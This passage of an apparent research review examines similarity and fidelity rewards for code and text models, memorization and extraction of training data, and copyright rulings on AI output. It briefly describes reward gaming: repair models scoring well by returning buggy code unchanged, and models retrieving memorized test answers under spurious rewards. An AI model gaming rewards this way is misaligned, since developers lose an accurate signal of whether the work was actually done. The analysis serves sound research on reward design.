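| Variables renamed | 0.71 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Built-in function | 0.33 | 0.20 | 5 |

Both scores put the only broken version first, because it differs from the reference by a single token.

CodeBLEU, a score designed for code, combines this kind of overlap with comparisons of the programs' syntax trees, which represent how their parts nest, and their data flow, meaning which values feed into which variables. These comparisons help when variables are renamed, because renaming changes neither the shape of the tree nor the flow of data. But the minus sign doesn't change them either, so the broken version still scores high. The version with the built-in function differs in both.

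These rewards also inherit any mistakes in the reference. If the original programmer left a bug, a completion that repeats it gets a perfect score.

### SWE-RL and the developers' own patch

In February 2025, researchers at Meta published SWE-RL, a method for training a model to fix problems in real software. The model received a description of a problem along with the relevant code, and wrote a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The reward compared this patch with the one the software's developers had written:

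$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the patch has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the developers' patch, from 0 to 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers used GRPO and never ran the code during training. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model fixed 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub. It also improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics, while a version trained by imitation got worse on average. The researchers acknowledged that comparing the code's text instead of its behavior could discourage the model from finding different fixes that work equally well.

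A small example shows how. Suppose the minus sign in the price function is the bug, and the developers fixed it by replacing that one line. *AgenticRepair* (2026), a study of an AI system that repairs security flaws, compares patches by dividing the number of changed lines they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|M \cap D|}{|M \cup D|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of lines that the model's patch changes, and $D$ is the set that the developers' patch changes. A model that wrongly changes the minus to a multiplication sign removes the same line as the developers but adds a different one. Its patch and the developers' have one line in common out of three, so it scores 0.33. A model that correctly switches to the built-in function removes four lines and adds one. It has one line in common with the developers out of six, so it scores 0.17.

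Real patches can differ even more. The *AgenticRepair* system submitted 298 patches. None was identical to its reference, and their average score was only 0.12, counting every patch whether or not it worked.

SWE-RL probably still worked partly because a model scores higher on similarity when it finds the right place to edit. The multiplication patch is wrong, but it changes the right line, and a model that has learned to find that line is closer to a correct fix than one that edits another file.

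### Similarity compared with tests

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons by training four models with one type of reward at a time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, rewarding the results of running the code worked best on three of five test sets. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this reward raised the share of problems the model solved on the first try from 88.4% to 91.5%, while rewarding similarity lowered it.

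Rewarding similarity to existing code modestly raised the HumanEval score of DiffuCoder, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. But its score on LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests, fell from 13.4% to 7.1%.

These problems call for short programs written from scratch. The evidence is less direct for repairs to existing software. To reduce shortcuts, *Kimi-Dev* (2025) based its reward on test results instead of the text similarity used in SWE-RL. It fixed 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. But the two projects also used different models and training methods, so the change of reward may explain only part of the gap between their scores.

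*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used similarity as the reward because running tests requires a separate software environment for each task, which had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training examples. It tried two measures, one that compared the text of the two patches and another that asked a 72-billion-parameter model whether they meant the same thing and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward.

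The table shows the share of SWE-bench problems that a 14-billion-parameter model fixed, averaged over four runs. In one setting the model received the files that needed changing, and in the other it received four files chosen by a search.

| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
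| Model's judgment of meaning | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Model's judgment, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Judging meaning did slightly better than comparing text, but most differences between rewards are under one percentage point and could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide. This fits the price example, where both patches score below 0.5 and the wrong one scores higher than the correct one.

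Meta later reduced the role of similarity. *CWM* (2025) describes the company's next coding model, which earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the hidden tests. If the patch failed, the model earned 0 when the patch's similarity to the developers' patch was above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Similarity therefore affected the reward only when a patch failed, which gave the model something to learn from problems it couldn't yet solve. The researchers saw benefits in early experiments.

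*SWE-RM* (2025) also found that a combined reward did best. A model trained with tests alone scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and adding scores from a trained reward model raised this to 54.8%. On four other sets of tasks, the reward model alone did about as well as tests alone. However, the reward model had learned to judge patches, not to measure text overlap, so its success doesn't apply to similarity scores.

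Tests are sometimes wrong too. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing. In 59.4% of them, OpenAI found flaws in the tests or task descriptions that could cause correct code to be rejected. Masud and colleagues nevertheless recommend using tests as the main reward wherever they exist, and similarity only as a supplement.

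Without tests, developers can at least compare more than wording. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) combines BLEU with comparisons of structure and data flow, so that a fix with different wording but the same meaning can earn credit. Its structural score is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also appear in the model's patch. Adding unnecessary code can't lower that share, so keeping patches short depends on the other comparisons.

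### Patches that change nothing

If the reward compares whole programs, a repair model can score well by returning the buggy code unchanged, just as an image editor can earn a high preservation score by returning the original picture. In the price example, the unrepaired function has an edit similarity of 0.95 to the reference solution, while the correct version that uses the built-in function scores 0.33. In a 500-token program with one wrong token, returning the code unchanged would score 0.998.

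Comparing patches instead of programs removes most of this incentive. A patch that changes nothing has no lines in common with the developers' patch, so it scores 0.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also explicitly gives a reward of 0 to a patch identical to the original code. A patch that the software can't read gets −1, and any other patch gets its similarity score. The rule shows that the developers considered the problem, but it doesn't show how often their model returned unchanged code.

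This rule can still reinforce changing nothing when the model's other attempts are unreadable. If three of four attempts are unreadable and the fourth changes nothing, the average reward is −0.75. The unchanged patch earns 0, so GRPO makes it more likely. This should matter less as the model learns the format, because any readable change earns at least 0.

A reward based on tests can rule out unchanged code more simply. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), the model receives a program and a test that the program fails. It earns 1 only if its repair passes that test and doesn't break anything that worked before. Unchanged code earns 0, but so does every other failed repair, so the reward doesn't show the model which failed repairs came closer. Meta kept similarity for failed attempts because of this same lack of guidance.

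### Whole repositories that match the original

Models can also match existing code that isn't in their input. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the developers' patches almost word for word. Some of the scores above may therefore partly reflect memorized code.

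Ding and colleagues looked for the same thing on a larger scale. They gave 13 leading models written specifications for 186 software projects, each based on a public GitHub repository. The models had to build each project from an empty folder, without internet access. A project counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test.

To detect recitation, the researchers split the generated code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculated the share that also appears in the original repository:

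$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

where $G_{12}$ and $R_{12}$ are the sequences from the generated and original code. Containment resembles the coverage measure used for summaries, but it ignores short matches such as common commands. It is also sensitive to small changes. A 100-token passage contains 89 sequences, and changing one token in the middle breaks 12 of them, which lowers containment from 100% to 87%. A containment of 90% is therefore hard to reach by coincidence.

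| Model | Projects solved | Highest containment | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

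Three Claude models each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 projects. Eight of the 13 models, including the six not shown here, never exceeded 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol had very little overlap but solved almost as many projects as the two leaders, so recitation isn't necessary for a high score.

It didn't guarantee a working project either. On projects with more than 50% containment, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With only about 25 projects in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. Even if the difference for Opus 5 is real, leaving out its 25 high-overlap projects would lower its score by only about one point.

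The link may be weak because containment divides by the amount of generated code. A model that copies half a repository and leaves out the rest can have a containment near 100% and still fail the tests.

### The same behavior in different code

A model can learn what a piece of code does and write different code that does the same thing, which a search for matching text would miss. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorization. It matters to companies that want to protect their software's logic as well as its wording, and it could complicate lawsuits over code assistants.

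The researchers tested four open models whose training data is public. They gave each model the first line of a function from that data, with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had the model write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten different inputs and compared the results. A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

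- The new version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its BLEU score against the original was below 0.75.
- An earlier version of the model, from before training on that data, failed to reproduce the behavior.

The last condition excludes functions that any competent model would write. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model reproduced the behavior on 80% of the inputs with a BLEU score of only 0.26, while the earlier version got none of them right.

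Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. These rates don't apply to code in general, because the researchers selected functions with distinctive logic that an author might want to protect.

In real code, as in the artificial price example, text similarity and the behavioral test often disagreed. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioral test flagged. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions with high text similarity did not behave like the original, often because the matching text was standard code or comments.

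The memorized logic had usually appeared many times in training. Python functions whose behavior the largest model reproduced without copying their text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Removing repeated text from the training data would leave most of these duplicates in place.

The study's main weakness is its comparison of each model with an earlier version. The later version had also trained on much other code, so it may have reproduced some functions because it had become better at programming. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this.

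### Tasks with one changed rule

Another way to expose recitation is to change a familiar task slightly and see whether the model's answer changes to match. If the original task is to add a list of prices, the new one might be to multiply them. A model that still returns the sum has followed the familiar pattern instead of the instruction.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, used GPT-5 to rewrite 1,518 programming tasks in this way. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each solution and adjusted the task description to match. Their Harmful Memorization Index multiplies two numbers:

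$$\text{HMI} = S \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{share of rewritten tasks solved}}{\text{share of original tasks solved}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the original solutions, with edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity weighted equally. On BigCodeBench, the harder of two task sets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 30.8% of the original tasks and about 17.1% of the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 0.44. With an $S$ of 0.21, its index was 0.09.

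The drop came mostly from the changed logic. When the researchers reworded BigCodeBench tasks without changing their meaning, the average relative drop was 5%, compared with 46% for the tasks with changed logic.

But the index is weaker evidence of recitation than a reader might expect from its name. An average similarity of 0.21 is low, and even a correct answer to a rewritten task should resemble the original solution, because the old and new solutions differ in only one place. A model could also fail simply because the new rule is harder for it to apply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that the index doesn't show whether a task was in the training data.

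Their most relevant result for rewards comes from training Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, by imitation of reference solutions and by reinforcement learning with a reward for code that works. They tested both on 228 BigCodeBench tasks kept out of training.

| Training | Original tasks solved | Harmful Memorization Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 0.072 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 27.6% | 0.182 |
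| Rewarding working code | 26.8% | 0.080 |

Imitation more than doubled the index, while rewarding working code barely changed it. Accuracy rose by only four tasks with imitation and two with the reward. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern. Because the test tasks were new to the model, the researchers interpret the rise in the index as greater reliance on familiar patterns, not as recitation of solutions to those tasks.

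### An experiment that could show cause

These studies show that models reproduce existing code, but not that a similarity reward made them do it. Ding and colleagues tested finished models without varying how they were trained. The models in Meeus and colleagues' study learned the functions by ordinary training on large collections of code, with no similarity reward. Imitation, as in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' comparison, is closest to a similarity reward, but it trains the model on the reference solution itself, token by token, while a similarity reward gives the model only a number for each attempt.

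A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and number of steps. One copy would earn its reward by passing tests, and another by writing code similar to a reference patch. The tasks should come from software written after the model's original training data was collected, so that the data can't contain the answers.

Each task would also need two correct reference patches with different wording, and a coin flip would decide which one the similarity reward uses. If that reward makes the model reproduce its references, the model's patches for these tasks should come to resemble the chosen wording more than the other. The copy trained with tests should show no such preference. Two models can write similar code for many reasons, but because the wording is chosen at random, only the reward could explain a preference for it.

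The same two models could then repair programs that neither had seen, including some with one rule changed. Counting how often each model returns a program unchanged would show whether the similarity reward also teaches a model to copy its input.

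## Whether rewards for fidelity increase memorization of training data

A model can copy any text in its prompt, but to recite a text that isn't there, it must have stored it during training. So a reward that teaches copying doesn't have to cause memorization, and the evidence so far suggests that it causes little. But rewards can make a model recite more of what it has already stored. New memorization comes mainly from training directly on texts or pictures, especially when the training set is small and repeated many times.

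### Why copying doesn't require storage

Suppose a model trains on thousands of news stories, including the one about the harbor bridge, and learns to return each story's opening sentence. It only needs to find the first sentence in the prompt and copy it word for word, a general skill that works just as well on a story it never trained on.

Training also puts little pressure on the model to store the words it copies. For a given reward, the size of the reinforcement learning update for a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Once the model has started copying "The harbor bridge closed to," the next word is in the prompt, so $p$ can be high. If $p$ is 0.99, the update is a hundredth of its maximum. Most of the learning happens where the model is undecided, such as at the start of a sentence, where it can either copy or write its own.

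A fidelity reward could encourage memorization if the source is missing from the prompt, as when a coding model is rewarded for matching a patch it isn't shown. It could also do so if training repeats the same few examples so often that the model can learn the right output for each prompt instead of a general skill.

A reward is an inefficient way to teach a model a text, because a single number per attempt carries little information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only outputs that the model already produces some of the time.

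### Measuring memorization of text

The usual test for memorization is prefix continuation. Researchers give the model part of a passage from its training data, often 50 tokens, and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely token, so each passage is either reproduced or not.

In normal use, models pick tokens partly at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate an extraction probability, the chance that the model produces exactly the right continuation:

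$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prefix and $y_1, \dots, y_{50}$ are the tokens that follow it in the original. A product of 50 probabilities is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, the result would be only 0.5%.

The researchers count a passage as memorized if its extraction probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To rule out chance, they ran the same test on a book published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had an extraction probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

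Exact matching misses passages that the model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate the total probability of all continuations within a few edits of the original. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text. Its most likely continuation was slightly different, so checking only that continuation for an exact match would have missed the passage. Also counting two close variants raised the probability to 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, allowing small changes raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as memorized from 1.42% to 2.57%.

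For long outputs, researchers find the longest spans shared with the original and calculate how much of the original those spans cover. Versions of this measure that allow gaps between matching words can also count common words that happen to appear in the same order.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared model outputs with training data by meaning instead of wording. One model wrote a math problem almost identical to one in its fine-tuning data, but with different wrong answer choices. The two problems' embeddings had a similarity of 0.986, while a comparison of characters gave 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that matching text alone would undercount the recoverable data at least tenfold. Comparing meaning can overcount, though, because two standard math problems may be similar without any memorization.

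A model can also pass any of these tests by copying from the prompt if the target text resembles something there. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) left out such examples. They also counted an example as memorized only if the model trained on it reproduced it almost exactly and a control model not trained on it didn't.

### How much models memorize from books

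Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They measured extraction coverage, the share of a book's text that lies in passages the model can reproduce. (Coverage for summaries is instead a share of the output.) The table shows how extraction coverage changes with the required extraction probability for two books and three models, all of which had trained on a collection that contains both books.

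| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
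| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorized the most, but even its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. It had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection, but it had memorized a few books almost completely. Given just the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

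The results also depend on how much text the model receives. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when given 800 tokens.

Commercial models memorize books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of its experiments recovered at most 10% of a book. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can still recite some of their training data, judging by the near-copies of public software that Ding and colleagues found.

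### Rewarding quotation from memory

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents Quote-Tuning, a method that trains a model to quote Wikipedia without being given the articles. The aim was to let readers check the model's answers by searching for the quoted words.

The researchers had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters write several answers to each of 20,000 questions from Google searches. They scored each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia. They then paired answers of similar length and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the answer in each pair that quoted more.

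The quoting score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on new questions and from 26.8% to 41.4% on a different set of questions. In a separate experiment, in which a model continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

The training clearly made the model recite more, but it probably added little to what the model had stored. The preferred answers were the model's own, so it could already produce the quotations in them. Sampling 32 answers from the model before this training and picking the one that quoted most gave a score of 50.4%, which accounts for most of the improvement. For article continuations, the same selection gave 47.9%, so training made a larger difference there. The score includes fragments of only four or five words, and many short quotations can score the same as a few long ones.

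Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, ran a more direct test with reinforcement learning. They gave each model the beginning of a text and rewarded it for writing a continuation similar to the real one. They also rewarded matches with the continuations of other texts, so that training wouldn't simply teach the model the real one. The version shown here gave the real continuation more weight when the model's probabilities suggested it had seen the text before.

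The table shows the share of sequences of three or more tokens from the real continuation that appeared in the model's output. The model made 32 attempts at each text.

| Text | When the model had seen it | Average attempt, before and after | Best attempt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Pretraining | 1.5% → 2.4% | 4.9% → 5.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | Pretraining | 7.6% → 6.0% | 16.7% → 16.1% |
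| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 2.4% → 5.0% | 8.1% → 9.5% |
| AIME competition problems | Fine-tuning | 5.7% → 11.9% | 14.7% → 17.2% |
| Olympiad problems | Fine-tuning | 5.0% → 10.9% | 11.7% → 15.3% |

The average attempt improved in every row except Wikipedia, usually by a much larger percentage than the best attempt. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at producing text they could already produce occasionally. The effect was strongest for text the models had seen late in training.

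The reward also increased recital more for texts the model had seen than for texts it hadn't. In pairs of AIME problems with one from the training data and one from outside it, the model's output resembled the original more closely for the problem it had seen 72.7% of the time before the reward training and 85.9% of the time after. Training the model to imitate the continuations made the two groups harder to tell apart, presumably because it taught the model the texts in both.

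Rewards can even accidentally lead a model to retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves on some well-known math tests even when developers reward it at random or for wrong answers. As training with rewards for wrong answers continued, the model became more confident of the correct answers to one such test but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the test, did not become more confident. The researchers could raise or lower Qwen's performance on the memorized test by strengthening or weakening particular neurons, which is good evidence that it was retrieving stored answers.

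### Training a model not to recite

Conversely, rewarding a model for paraphrasing its training data instead of reproducing it reduces memorization. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, took passages from the web and picked the 16,000 that a model reproduced most closely. They had a larger model paraphrase each passage, then used DPO to train the original model to prefer the paraphrase to the memorized text.

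The researchers also used a version of the training in which an instruction in the prompt either allowed or forbade copying, and the preferred text changed to match. They applied this version to Tulu 3, which other developers had made from Llama 3.1 8B through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning.

In the table, a passage counts as recited if the model's output matches more than half the words of the original continuation, in the same order. Quotation recall is the share of requests for the opening of a named public-domain book or poem where the model's answer meets the same standard.

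| Model | Book passages recited | Web passages recited | Quotation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 1.6% | 21.6% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B with the switch, copying forbidden | 0.6% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B with the switch, copying allowed | 0.4% | 16.1% | 27.5% |

ParaPO almost entirely stopped the model from reciting books, but the model also lost most of its ability to quote on request. The version with a switch to allow or forbid copying shows that the text was still memorized, since that model recalled 27.5% of the quotations with copying allowed and 10.5% with copying forbidden.

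Ordinary instruction tuning had already cut recitation of book passages from about 16% to 1.2%, while recall of quotations rose slightly. A low recitation rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized little, and the higher quoting score in Zhang, Marone and colleagues' experiment is likewise weak evidence that their model had memorized more.

ParaPO worked best with training passages that the model had memorized. With randomly chosen passages, it lowered the rate at which the model recited books only to 12.6%. Training the model to imitate the paraphrases, but not to prefer them to the originals, lowered the rate to 11.8%.

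### Memorization through a reward model

Pappu and colleagues tested whether a model can pick up new material through its reward. They generated 6,554 Python programs and used them at different stages of training a code-completion model, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemini.

When the code model imitated the programs directly, it memorized 17.6% of those in the main test. In another version, the researchers trained the reward model on the programs and showed the code model only their beginnings during reinforcement learning. The code model then memorized 0.9%.

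Some of the programs contained invented file paths that included people's names. The model reproduced these paths in 50% of completions after being trained to imitate the programs, and in none after being trained through the reward model. A single reward score evidently conveys very little of the text used to train the reward model.

Learning directly from preferences carries a higher risk of memorization. Pappu and colleagues also tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains on the preferred and rejected texts. Two Gemma models trained this way memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs in the main test, about as much as Gemini had memorized by imitation. However, they reproduced only 0.6% of the file paths. The comparison with Gemini is also less exact because the models differ.

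Reinforcement learning didn't fully erase what a model had memorized earlier. One model had memorized 319 programs by imitation and could still reproduce 43% to 47% of them after reinforcement learning. It also reproduced file paths in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning, a rate that stayed the same under a strong KL penalty but fell to 12.6% under a weak one. A strong KL penalty therefore also preserves what the starting model had memorized.

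### Image models and a handful of pictures

Researchers usually detect memorized images with SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies, including altered ones. A high cosine similarity between two images' SSCD embeddings suggests a copy. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) generates 20 images for each prompt and counts the prompt's training image as memorized if at least one scores above 0.7. Some researchers also use a looser threshold of 0.6.

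Research on image memorization still relies heavily on old models. In November 2026, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, with 500 prompts already known to produce memorized images. Chen, Vice and colleagues say in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) that near-duplicates are rare and hard to obtain from modern models. They could include only about 25 in a test set of 1,200 image pairs, along with about 200 that copied only the style of a training image. The researchers assembled this set, so these numbers don't show how often models copy in normal use.

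Memorization is much more common after fine-tuning on a few pictures, which people do to teach a model to draw a particular pet, object or artistic style. The model repeatedly reconstructs the same pictures, usually from a caption and random noise. The input contains no clean reference image, so the details have to come from the model's weights. Both the repetition and the lack of a reference favor storage.

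Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, tested models fine-tuned on ten pictures by each of 20 artists, or on small sets of pictures of 30 objects. In most cases, they could recover about 20% of the training pictures. In *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), models tended to memorize under all four fine-tuning methods when there were only ten training images.

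A model trained on a single picture can learn the background before the subject. *T-LoRA* (2025) shows a model learning to draw a particular cat from one photo. After 200 training steps, its pictures included a flower from the photo, but the cat didn't yet look right.

Longer training can also increase memorization. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), image models first learn to produce new images and begin to make near-exact replicas only after further training. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the similarity between Stable Diffusion 2.1's outputs and the closest training images doubled between 8,192 and 262,144 steps of training. Stopping training early can therefore prevent much of the memorization.

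These models learned by reconstruction, so the results don't show that a likeness reward has the same effect. Chen, Vice and colleagues suggest that memorization partly comes from a strong link between particular captions and images. If so, rewarding a model for matching its prompt might strengthen that link, but they didn't test such a reward. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to lower the similarity to training images. A competing method reduced similarity further, but it also reduced image quality and made the images follow their prompts less closely.

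### When the source stays in the prompt

No published study appears to have trained a model to copy from sources in its prompt and then tested whether it could recite them when they were no longer there. The closest evidence comes from Pappu and colleagues, who tested whether a model memorized the prompts used in its reinforcement learning. After 70 passes through the prompts, with only a weak KL penalty, the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them. The rate stayed below 1% for the larger Gemini Pro.

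When a model is trained to summarize documents or answer from them, the source is part of the prompt, so a similarly low rate is a reasonable guess. But the rate may be higher, because a faithfulness reward can lead the model to write out the same source many times, giving it more chances to store the text. Pappu and colleagues' reward gave the model no particular reason to repeat its prompts. Barbero and colleagues also found that open models can reproduce problems used in their reinforcement learning, often with small changes that a comparison of wording would miss.

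CopyPasteLLM, however, which Long and colleagues trained to copy from supplied passages, came to rely less on what it had learned in earlier training. This is some evidence against the idea that learning to copy makes a model rely more on its memory, although, as the ParaPO results show, it doesn't mean that the knowledge was gone.

The risk of memorization is probably greatest when a developer trains directly on a small set of preferred answers full of copied text. CopyPasteLLM's training, which used only 365 questions, came close to this. Pham and colleagues' models had less opportunity to memorize because they were trained on about ten times as many questions and saw each only once. Researchers could test for memorization in either case by giving the models from before and after this training the first 50 tokens of each source and comparing how often they continue it correctly.

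## Copyright rulings on AI output that reproduces its sources

A company can infringe copyright if its AI model reproduces someone's work, whether the words came from the model's input or its training data. Courts have begun to rule on how much of a source a chatbot may repeat, and on whether a model that can reproduce a work is a copy of it. They disagree on the second question, and several of the most important cases are still open. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

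### What counts as copying in law

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, in whole or in part. It protects the way an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts. Anyone may report that a harbor bridge closed to trucks on May 3, but republishing a whole article about the closure usually requires permission.

No fixed number of words separates a lawful extract from an unlawful one. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of about 200,000 words. Though short, the extract included what the court considered the heart of the book. The EU's highest court held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even 11 words from a newspaper article could count as a reproduction if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

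US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar. The person suing must show that the other side actually copied, since two writers can produce the same sentence independently. The court then compares the protected expression and ignores facts, ideas and stock phrases.

Even a substantial copy is lawful in the United States if it is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

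EU law has a list of specific exceptions instead. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Maciej Szpunar, 2026) sets out the exception that matters most for AI training, which covers text and data mining. It allows people to copy works they have lawful access to so that they can analyze them automatically, for example to find patterns and trends, unless the copyright owner has opted out.

### Documents fetched to answer a question

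Szpunar's opinion concerns a lawsuit against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, over answers from the Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how EU law applies. As an Advocate General, Szpunar advises the CJEU's judges, who don't have to follow his advice. He delivered the opinion on November 3, 2026, and the judges have yet to rule.

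Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, which is separate from an author's copyright. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar thinks this right, like copyright, does not protect facts. He would look at how the chatbot obtained the article and what it did with it. Google could infringe the right by getting around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if an answer recognizably reuses the article's expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original.

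Paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful under this test (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. He would hold the provider responsible if such reuse is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

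Like Company's own example does not seem to meet Szpunar's test, although Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google. One of Like Company's websites had reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, it described a pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep and reported that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment, none of which was in the article.

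According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court described the dispute as concerning chatbot text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. But Gemini's answer contained so many invented details that it couldn't easily replace the article. A faithfulness reward would have discouraged Gemini from inventing the pool. If the reward had led it to repeat the article's sentences instead, Google's legal position would have been worse.

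In the United States, Advance Local Media and other publishers are suing the AI company Cohere. They allege that its chatbot reproduces their articles or summarizes them so closely that readers have no reason to visit their sites. They are also suing for trademark infringement, because the chatbot invented articles and attributed them to the publishers.

In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York let both claims continue. Cohere had argued that its summaries only conveyed facts. McMahon found that some of them plausibly also borrowed an article's wording or followed its organization and style. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Cohere had infringed any copyrights.

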